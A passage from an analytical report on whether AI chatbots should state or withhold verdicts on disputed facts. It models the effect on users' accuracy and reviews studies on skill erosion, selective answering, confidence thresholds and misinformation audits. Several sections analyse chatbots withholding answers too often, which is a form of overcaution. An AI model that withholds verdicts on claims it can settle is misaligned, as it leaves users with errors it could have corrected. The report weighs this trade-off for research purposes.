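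That figure probably overstates any lasting loss. Before people used the chatbot each day, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first (95% interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). Some of the larger drop may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom could explain part of the decline. If the whole 6.8 points were a lasting loss, it would cancel the gain in the earlier example when d is 0.2, but not when d is 0.5.

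Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested stating against withholding more closely, with 961 people. One group received an AI verdict with supporting evidence. A second explored evidence with the AI's guidance but received no verdict, a third searched for evidence alone after some search advice, and a fourth read unrelated news. Both AI groups improved most at first. Ten days later, on claims they hadn't seen before, they did no better than the news group. The people who had searched for themselves did much better.

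So the verdict did no measurable damage compared with not practising, but it didn't build the skill that independent searching seemed to build. Guiding people through the evidence without giving a verdict didn't build it either. On these results, a chatbot that withholds its verdict protects users' judgement only if they then search for themselves, and many probably wouldn't. The researchers added the self-search group in a later phase, so differences between the people recruited in each phase may explain some of its advantage. They also cite earlier work in which asking people to search online sometimes increased their belief in false claims.

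Research on schoolwork gives clearer evidence of a loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better at maths practice than those without it, then 17% worse in an exam without AI. These are relative changes, so they can't serve directly as values of e.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Participants practised with or without a chatbot, then all worked on three problems alone.

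| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone after practising without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, and the chatbot could help weak participants avoid exclusion. In the improved version, they screened people with a test before the practice instead. Of those given the chatbot, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had practised without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

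These results are relevant because a verdict is more like a direct answer than a hint, but they come from tests given immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use. Judging a claim about ballots also takes different skills from adding fractions. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes measuring how well people judge unfamiliar claims without help months after they practised, including whether they suspend judgement when the evidence is too weak. A trial that used this measure to compare people given verdicts with people given none could estimate e for the choice between stating and withholding. The existing studies make some erosion plausible, but they don't show whether it is closer to 1 point or 20.

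### Remedies other than silence

Even if erosion is large, there may be better ways to prevent it than withholding verdicts. In the example with d at 0.5, withholding gives up 100,000 true beliefs per million users on every question. Suppose stating verdicts would cause 25 points of erosion, which would turn the 10-point gain into a loss of 2.5 points. If support for local newspapers, fact-checkers and public forums kept erosion to 15 points, stating would instead produce a gain of 2.5 points. Withholding by one company may also achieve little, because its users can get verdicts from a competitor.

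Kallel and El Louadi prefer this kind of remedy. They consider limits on AI accuracy politically infeasible and recommend better ways of pooling verified human knowledge. The knowledge-collapse model partly supports them, because better pooling helps at every level of AI accuracy. But the collapse threshold rises so slowly with the scale of pooling that rapid progress in AI could overtake it.

The averaging model points to slower updating, which is awkward for a chatbot that people ask about last week's news. A company could get some of the benefit by letting the chatbot read new official records immediately but learn slowly from online opinion. Another option would be to send a county's election questions to a local system that relies on the county's records and local reporters rather than on what the whole internet believes about the ballots. But in the model, everyone agrees which community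 has first-hand knowledge of a topic, and people who distrust the election office would dispute which community that is.

Chatbots could also help people learn while giving answers. In the news experiment by Rani and colleagues, people were better at detecting fake news on their own after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, though this was only a correlation. In the study by Churina and colleagues, however, guided conversations left no lasting advantage.

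Users might limit the damage by investigating for themselves when a verdict turns out to be wrong, but on disputed facts people often never learn that a verdict was false, so they would have no reason to investigate. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. In the paradox, copying others takes less effort than investigating, but as more people copy, the information they copy goes out of date, and the average person ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. The paradox remained when the simulations included an AI that learned from the population's average belief, but it disappeared when people could investigate for themselves after copying had failed them.

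## The case for answering some questions and not others

A company can apply the break-even test to each question and let its chatbot give a verdict only where its accuracy is high enough. Those who favour this approach accept that withholding a verdict leaves people's existing errors uncorrected and that false verdicts add new ones. They argue that the balance between these harms varies from question to question.

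Suppose people who ask about disputed facts would be right 65% of the time without the chatbot, and half of them adopt its verdict when it gives one. The chatbot is right 95% of the time on the 60% of questions that are easy for it, and 55% of the time on the 40% that are hard. A verdict then raises users' accuracy by 15 percentage points on an easy question and lowers it by 5 on a hard one. If the chatbot gives a verdict on every question, users' accuracy rises by an average of 7 points.

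| Policy | From easy questions | From hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always state | +9 points | −2 points | +7 points |
| Answer selectively | +9 points | 0 | +9 points |
| Always withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot's overall accuracy is 79%, far above the 65% needed to break even. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have the chatbot always state its verdict, and wouldn't notice that doing so loses two points.

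If the company can tell the two kinds of question apart, selective answering can't do worse than a fixed policy. As in Good's theorem, the extra choice does no harm, because the company can still decide to answer every question.

### When the chatbot misjudges which questions are hard

In practice, the chatbot will sometimes stay silent on an easy question and answer a hard one. In this example, the first mistake costs three times as much as the second, because it gives up a gain of 15 points to avoid a loss of 5. Easy questions are also more common. If the chatbot misjudges the same share of each kind, the average gain is:

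| Share of questions misjudged | Gain from selective answering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 points |
| 10% | 7.9 points |
| 20% | 6.8 points |
| 30% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |

Always stating the verdict gains 7 points, so selective answering is better only if the chatbot misjudges whether to answer on fewer than about 18% of questions. Deference and reach don't affect that limit, because they multiply every gain and loss equally. If the chatbot misjudges 50% of questions, its choices about when to answer are no better than chance, and it loses half the benefit of always answering.

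Even if a chatbot's estimates of its own accuracy are perfect, it can withhold the wrong verdicts, because questions that are hard for it are often hard for people too. Suppose users are right 75% of the time on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, which still averages 65%. Always stating a verdict still gains 7 points, but now 6 come from the easy questions and 1 from the hard ones. A chatbot that withheld its verdict whenever its accuracy was only 55% would lose the point from the hard questions. The rule therefore has to be based on how accurate the chatbot is compared with its users on the same kind of question, and a company that grades only its chatbot's answers doesn't learn how accurate its users are.

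A chatbot can be biased as well as inaccurate in choosing which questions to answer. It might give verdicts on one party's false claims but only list the different views on the other party's false claims. Even if every verdict were true, its users would probably conclude that one party lies far more than the other.

### Answering only above a confidence threshold

Under the usual rule, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error. This threshold comes from Kalai and colleagues' tests. A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%.

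Models don't seem to follow this rule by themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied up to 100. The questions ranged from school maths to HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

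The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's reported confidence. When the penalty was 10 or more, this raised the average HLE score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5 mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash.

However, all ten models scored below 0 on HLE even with the threshold, so a model that never answered would have done better. Their reported confidence was too high for the rule to work properly. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 points. The gap may be smaller on ordinary disputed claims, which are rarely as difficult as HLE questions.

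Rewarding abstention appears to work better than threatening a penalty. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0.4 for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of a set of obscure factual questions, compared with 97% without these instructions.

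The researchers made the model guess on the questions it had declined, to see whether its answers would have been wrong. It had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. When they merely told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the right ones.

These rates make it possible to test selective answering on the opening example. If users' errors are unrelated to the chatbot's, selective answering beats always stating when:

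(share of wrong verdicts withheld) / (share of right verdicts withheld) > [a/(1 − a)] / [u/(1 − u)]

With a at 0.79 and u at 0.65, the right-hand side is about 2.0. The reward-based prompt gives a ratio of 3.3 and would raise the gain from 7 points to about 8.7. The simple instruction gives a ratio of 1.6 and would reduce the gain to 5.6, because it makes the AI withhold too many correct verdicts.

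Withholding a verdict becomes harder to justify as a chatbot gets more accurate. If a were 0.95, the right-hand side would be about 10, and neither prompt would come close to that. The withholding rates also come from trivia questions, about half of which GPT-5 mini got wrong without special instructions. The rates could be worse for political claims, where a false story may appear on so many websites that the model is confident of it.

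### Advisers that choose when to speak

A rule can depend on the user as well as the question. In the earlier example, half the users were right 90% of the time, half were right 50% of the time, and the chatbot was right 75% of the time. If everyone deferred 40% of the time, giving all users a verdict would raise average accuracy by 2 points, while giving it only to the poorly informed half would raise it by 5. A chatbot can't tell which half someone belongs to, but it could ask what they believe and why before answering.

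In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a program that decides when to show people an algorithm's advice. Participants recruited online read descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to violate the terms of pretrial release. An algorithm made its own estimate. The program used both estimates and showed the participant the algorithm's only if it predicted that the algorithm's would be more accurate. Noti and Chen trained the program on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants.

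The experiment had 1,096 participants, who each judged 50 defendants. An estimate's score was 1 minus its squared error, so higher is better.

| When participants saw the advice | Average score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

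Selective advice did best among the policies a real system could use, but its lead over constant advice was small. In 74% of cases, the program chose correctly whether to advise. Perfect choices would have made the lead over constant advice about five times as large.

The kind of mistakes people made also changed, which the average doesn't show. With selective advice, participants missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice, but wrongly flagged 23% of those who kept to their terms, compared with 38%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

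People accepted advice more than twice as often when it appeared only some of the time. This held even when the cases with advice were chosen at random, so rarity probably explains more of the increase than good selection does. If chatbot users behaved the same way, selective answering would raise deference as well as accuracy. In the opening example, raising d from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase the gain from 9 points to 12.6. But users would also adopt more of the false verdicts that the chatbot failed to withhold.

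#### Charging for each piece of advice

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a person who makes a series of decisions, such as a driver or gamer. At each step, the machine can recommend an action or "defer", which leaves the person to act as usual. The adherence level is the probability that the person takes the recommended action. It differs from d because it includes people who would have taken that action anyway.

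The model can also charge the machine a fixed amount, β, for every recommendation, since constant advice annoys people. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy then speaks only where doing so adds at least β, compared with leaving the person alone from then on. For a single factual question, using the report's simple model of deference, the condition becomes:

d(a − u) > β

Deference now affects whether the chatbot should speak, which it didn't in the basic calculation. Suppose β is 2 points and the chatbot is 20 points more accurate than its users. Giving a verdict is worthwhile if half of them would adopt it, a gain of 10 points, but not if only one in twenty would, a gain of 1 point.

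Someone who asks a chatbot a question is unlikely to find an answer annoying, so if annoyance were the only concern, β should be close to zero. A better reason to penalise verdicts is that they may erode users' own judgement, which would favour giving them only on questions where they help a lot. Nobody has measured that erosion well enough to set β.

#### Predicting whether people will accept the advice

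Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, design an adviser for experts such as radiologists, who make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Only advice that contradicts the expert's decision can improve it, and resolving a contradiction takes the expert's time. The system therefore estimates how likely the expert is to accept a contrary recommendation, given the expert's confidence and the confidence the AI would report. It uses this estimate, each side's chance of being right, and the time the expert would spend to calculate the expected value of giving the advice. If that value is negative, it withholds the advice.

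A yes-or-no question on which the two disagree gives a simplified version of the calculation. Exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right with probability q and the expert accepts its advice with probability p, the advice raises the chance of a correct decision by:

p(2q − 1)

When q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the gain is 30 percentage points. A very confident expert who would accept the advice only 10% of the time gains 6 points, which may not justify the interruption.

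This design also implies that a less accurate AI can be a better adviser than the most accurate one if it is strong where a particular expert is weak. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the idea on real decision data but simulated how people respond to advice, so their results depend partly on how realistic that simulation is.

On public questions, the rule would tend to make the system withhold corrections from the people who most need them. People who are certain that the county overcounted ballots, for example, are probably the least likely to accept a correction. Withholding makes sense when a disagreement would take up a radiologist's morning, but a two-sentence reply about ballots takes only a few seconds to read, so even a small chance that the reader will accept it is enough to justify it.

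### Withholding part of an answer

A reply usually contains several claims, and the chatbot can be sure of some but not others. Suppose a user asks whether a county had more ballots than registered voters. If the chatbot knows it didn't but isn't certain of the exact count, it can say "No" and leave out the number.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared ways of handling the doubtful parts of a reply. At IBM, 148 of the researchers' colleagues read biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Some saw the original text, and others saw a version that highlighted the false parts, highlighted the true parts, removed the false parts or made them vague. A vague version might say that someone moved abroad in the 1950s instead of naming the wrong city and year. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia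 page to check.

| Treatment of the biography | Statements judged correctly | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Hiding the errors led to better judgements than highlighting them. It also led to better judgements than showing the original text, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hiding errors is better than doing nothing. People who saw the errors highlighted opened the Wikipedia page 37% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw the original text. That difference could also be due to chance, but some people may have taken the highlighting to mean that the text had already been checked.

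Human annotators had marked which facts were false, so the system never hid a true statement or left a false one in place. An automatic system would make both mistakes, and its users would have little chance of noticing, because a vague sentence reads as smoothly as a precise one. The increase in trust was reasonable because the edited biographies were more accurate. If the labels were automatic and poor, people might trust the system just as much with less reason to.

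### Why reach favours checking before answering

On a hard question, the chatbot can also find out more before it decides whether to state a verdict. In the opening example, checking one of the hard questions might raise the chatbot's accuracy from 55% to 95%. Its verdict would then produce 15 extra true beliefs per hundred users, instead of 5 fewer.

The company pays for a check once, however many people ask. The benefit grows with the number of people who receive the improved verdict. If the check costs K, raises accuracy by g, and each extra true belief is worth v in money, it is better than answering unchecked when:

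N × d × g × v > K

Suppose a $500 check on the ballot claim halves the chance of error, and each further $500 halves it again. The money might pay someone to call the election office and compare its records. The chatbot's accuracy starts at 65%, deference is 0.4 and a true belief is worth 10 cents.

| People asking the same question | Checks worth paying for | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
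| 10,000 | 0 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 82.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 97.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 8 | 99.9% |

Real checks would stop helping sooner, because later sources often repeat earlier ones. The table still shows why people are partly right to think that a system with a huge audience should be more careful, even though reach favors neither stating nor withholding a verdict in the basic model.

In this calculation, N is the number of people who ask about the same claim. A chatbot with a billion users may receive only 30 questions about a rumour in one village. No company would pay a researcher to investigate it, so selective answering matters most for the many small questions that nobody will check. A national rumour that a million people ask about is worth investigating properly.

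The chatbot also has to decide whether to give a provisional verdict while the check is under way. In the ballot example, it is 65% accurate before the check, and its users would be 60% accurate alone, so a provisional verdict is better than waiting if only true beliefs count. If 50,000 people ask during the check, the provisional verdict adds an expected 1,000 true beliefs. The chatbot should wait on questions where it is less accurate than its users.

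### What developers' policies assume

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, including to generate training data, so its wording can influence Claude's replies.

The constitution says Claude should be careful about nudging people towards its own views, because it talks with so many people at once that doing so "could have an outsized effect on society". Claude can still "assert that some things are false", but it should prefer approaches that help people weigh evidence and don't lead to "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

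Claude's instructions on contested topics separate facts from opinions. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. It should also "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness when asked about politically sensitive topics", and try to represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The question about the county's ballots is politically sensitive, but if the official figures clearly settle it, these instructions favour a plain "No".

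The document also limits when silence is acceptable. It never treats an unhelpful reply as "an automatically safe choice", and it classes "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" as a breach of honesty. Claude could leave out a number because it is unsure of it, but not to avoid complaints. It should express as much confidence as the evidence supports, even if official bodies disagree.

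Anthropic attaches no numbers to these instructions. The assumptions in the table are inferred from the wording, and the company may have had other reasons for choosing that wording.

| Instruction | Assumption it seems to make |
|---|---|
| Say when a claim is false | On settled facts, a is above u |
| Give several perspectives where the evidence is divided | a is close to u, or a false belief is much worse than doubt |
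| Take care because of scale | Some harms grow faster than N, such as shared errors in a vote or the loss of independent judgement |
| Encourage trust that responds to reliability | Users can learn to accept true verdicts more often than false ones, so h can exceed f |

Consensus is only a rough substitute for the break-even test. Experts may be divided on a question that the chatbot gets right 70% of the time and the public 50%. With d at 0.5, listing the views without choosing one would lower accuracy by 10 points compared with stating a verdict. The constitution doesn't require Claude to stop at listing the views, since it could describe both and then say which it thinks is more likely and how sure it is.

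Another passage closely fits the expected-value approach. In it, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them, because its decisions are more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic's examples are requests that a few people might misuse, but the exercise also works for verdicts, because the best reply about the ballots depends on how it affects users who would otherwise be right, wrong or undecided.

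OpenAI's guidance, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, regardless of what the user already believes. That ranking makes most sense for someone who has no belief yet, though this is again an inference and concerns only the ranking.

Such a ranking could keep a chatbot silent too often if it were the only rule applied to disputed facts, because the threshold for people with no belief can be far higher than the threshold for a mixed group (90% against 57% in the earlier comparison). Anthropic's wording is less open to this problem because it includes the failure to provide useful information among the downsides of an unhelpful reply.

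## How accurate AI systems and their users are on disputed questions

The AI's accuracy, a, and the accuracy its users would reach without it, u, both depend heavily on which questions people ask. If researchers test a chatbot on one list of claims and the public on another, the gap between the two scores may come entirely from differences between the lists. Few studies have tested both on the same claims.

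### An early experiment with both on the same headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, to assess 40 political headlines. They showed the headlines to a representative sample of 2,159 people in the United States. Half the headlines were true, and they were split evenly between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment, some could click a button to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by people.

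| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT said false | ChatGPT was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT gave a verdict on 25 headlines and was right on 21 (84%), but people who saw its assessments judged the headlines no better than people who didn't. The researchers measured "discernment", the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. If half the headlines are true and every answer is yes or no, a two-point change in discernment changes the number of correct answers by one per hundred.

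Showing everyone ChatGPT's assessments lowered discernment by 4.5 points (95% interval from a 10.0-point fall to a 0.9-point rise), or about two fewer correct answers per hundred, though this could be due to chance. Offering a button to view the assessments changed almost nothing. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, or nine more correct answers per hundred.

Six headlines account for most of the fall. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false dropped by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it labeled uncertain rose by 9.1. Weighted by the number of headlines, these changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall. The other 34 headlines, including all 18 that ChatGPT correctly labeled false, produced no net improvement.

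Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from true headlines, where belief rose by 15.6 points. Belief in false headlines hardly changed. Readers apparently needed reassurance about true news, but ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines. Its high accuracy on false headlines helped little, perhaps because readers already doubted most of them.

Among people who could press a button to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline, those who pressed it were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled as false. This doesn't establish that the assessments misled them, because they chose when to press the button and may have checked the headlines they already found believable.

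### How the mix of true and false claims changes a

ChatGPT's 84% figure applies to a list in which half the headlines are true. The table changes only that share and holds fixed how ChatGPT responds to true headlines and to false ones.

| Share of headlines that are true | Share on which ChatGPT gives a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 63% | 84% |
| 90% | 41% | 56% |

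This chatbot looks almost perfect on a list of mostly false claims, such as a fact-checker's archive, but its verdicts are right little more than half the time on a list of mostly true ones. Wack and Warren's figures suggest that about half of the posts X users ask about are true, so the middle row is probably closest to ordinary use.

Many tests of newer chatbots contain only false claims, so a program that answered "false" to everything would score 100%. These tests measure how often a chatbot rejects false claims, but an expected-value model of disputed questions also needs data on how often it accepts true ones.

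### False claims and refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. It uses three prompts for each claim: one neutral, one worded as if the claim were true, and one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). The table combines several audits. The last column leaves out replies that gave no answer.

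| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 74% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 79% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) attributes the rise in false claims, from 18% to 35% of prompts, to web search. Chatbots that once declined to discuss recent events began to answer from whatever they found online, including sites that propagandists had set up for them to find. But chatbots seem to have improved if non-answers also count as failures, because the share of prompts that ended in either a false claim or no answer fell from 49% to 35% over the same year (NewsGuard, 2025).

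Counting a refusal as a failure amounts to assuming that every user who gets one goes on to believe the falsehood (u = 0), while counting only false claims amounts to assuming that they all find the truth by themselves (u = 1). Between the two Augusts, the chatbots went from answering 69 of every 100 prompts to answering all of them, which produced 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Assuming the two audits are comparable, the change produced more true beliefs only if fewer than 45% of users (14/31) would otherwise have been right on the 31 newly answered prompts.

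The audits may not be comparable, because each uses a new set of ten claims. The rate of false answers rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, and the chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, which is between the July and August rates, so the audits show no steady trend.

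Differences between chatbots were larger. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its replies, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and a chatbot from the company Inflection in 57%. Each chatbot was given three prompts for each of ten claims, so these figures represent 3, 5, 12 and 17 replies out of 30, and chatbots next to each other in the ranking could easily swap places if the test were repeated.

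These rates probably overstate how often an honest question gets a false answer. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the hostile prompts by saying that some people use chatbots to confirm their views or produce propaganda. That is a good reason to test for misuse, but someone who tricks a chatbot into writing a false article is unlikely to be persuaded by it, so those replies don't belong in an estimate of *a*.

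#### A newer test without hostile prompts

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that left out such prompts. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots, all with web access.

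*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked propaganda stories in about three-quarters of 180 replies. A reply counted as a debunk only if it started with an accurate answer, analysed the claim accurately and ended with the right conclusion. Twelve replies didn't challenge the story at all, which leaves roughly 33 that were mixed. In one of these, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

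Accuracy on these stories is about 0.75 if mixed replies count as wrong and 0.93 if they count as right. The lower figure seems to better reflect what a typical reader would take away, since many people won't read as far as a sixth paragraph. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the replies counted as failures contained useful context and links.

AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the chatbots. Google's were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared. People who say they never use chatbots may therefore be getting verdicts from these less accurate summaries.

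AI models are also more accurate on claims that someone has already checked. Abu-Fadel reports that researchers including Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, tested AI models on false stories with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their work may not account for the whole 17-point gap.

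The language of the question may also matter. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. NPR ran its own test only in English.

### Political fact-checks and viral posts

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive, which contains both true and false ones. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and none was newer than March 2025. Each model had to rate the claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale.

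The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with how often it gives the rating when a claim deserves it. Macro F1 averages these scores over the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Without help, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and versions that reason step by step before answering did little better. Web search improved the scores moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of those articles, GPT-4o scored 0.90.

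Neither the low scores nor the high one is a good estimate of a. The low scores are too low because a model gets no credit for rating a claim "Mostly true" when PolitiFact rates it "True", though its readers would end up roughly right. The paper cites earlier work by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy with only two labels, true and false, but did far worse on the full scale, identifying only 10% of the "True" claims. The 0.90 is too high because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so it measures how well a model can find and repeat a published answer. In the first week of the rumour about the county's ballots, there might be no published answer.

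For viral posts, Grok's 57.9% agreement with the fact-checkers hired by Renault, Mosleh and Rand allows a rough estimate. If each checker is right 71.6% of the time, there are only two answers and Grok's mistakes are unrelated to the checkers', then:

0.716a + 0.284(1 − a) = 0.579

This gives an a of about 0.68, but the estimate is fragile because the sample was small and Grok often gives mixed answers. It is well below the 93% for stories that fact-checkers have already addressed, which makes sense if many viral posts are too new or too minor for anyone to have checked.

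### Questions about the day's news

Chatbots with web access can now report what established news outlets published a few hours earlier. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The questions covered details such as exact figures, names and places. Over 14 days, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly.

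Chatbots score lower when they have to write the answer themselves than when they choose from four options. The best systems' scores fall by 11 to 13%, to roughly 81 to 85%. Users don't normally supply four options, so the lower figures are a better guide to the accuracy they get. Accuracy was also worse in Hindi than in other languages, and it dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. People who ask about rumours often include such a premise without knowing it.

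*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, has less encouraging results. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20% (EBU, 2025). Sourcing was the most common fault, at 31%. In one answer, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as if it were news.

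The 20% is not the share of verdicts that were wrong, since an answer can be right about whether something happened and still misquote a minister. The broadcasters also asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own news sites where possible, which may have created sourcing problems that ordinary users wouldn't meet. The people grading the answers work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round of the study to 37% in the second.

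Some questions were much harder than others. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 18% for whether Türkiye is in the EU and 9% for how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll was still changing when people asked.

A 2026 study by the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Like the EBU's figure, the 36% includes answers with an error anywhere in them, so it is at most loosely related to *a*.

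### What people believe without the AI

Most of the evidence on unaided judgement comes from experiments in which people rate true and false headlines. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers on such experiments, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news.

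That gap gives a rough value of u. If ratings of true and false headlines follow two bell curves of equal width, and people believe whatever they rate above the midpoint between the two curves, they are right about 71% of the time. The figure for single judgements may be lower, because some studies average each person's ratings before comparing them, which makes the gap look wider.

People were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so their accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims, as ChatGPT's did. This tendency would explain why human fact-checks in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues mostly helped with true headlines.

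Tests that require a yes-or-no answer can't record suspended judgement. If undecided people guess, half of them will be right by luck. In the ballot case, 60% of users would be right and 15% undecided, so a forced choice would give a score of 67.5% instead of 60%. When a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, the inflated score is useful because it equals the break-even accuracy for that case. If only true beliefs count, it is higher than the accuracy the AI needs.

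Self-reports can't replace tests of how well people judge news. In the month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting false news while their performance declined, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

#### Why divided questions put u near one half

If a researcher picks questions because people disagree about them, u will be close to one half. If 55% of people give one answer and 45% the other, u must be 0.55 or 0.45, however well informed they are.

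Let w be the share of people in the majority and m, as before, the probability that the majority is right. The average value of u across many such questions is then:

mw + (1 − m)(1 − w)

| Size of the majority (w) | u if the majority is right 70% of the time | u if the majority is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

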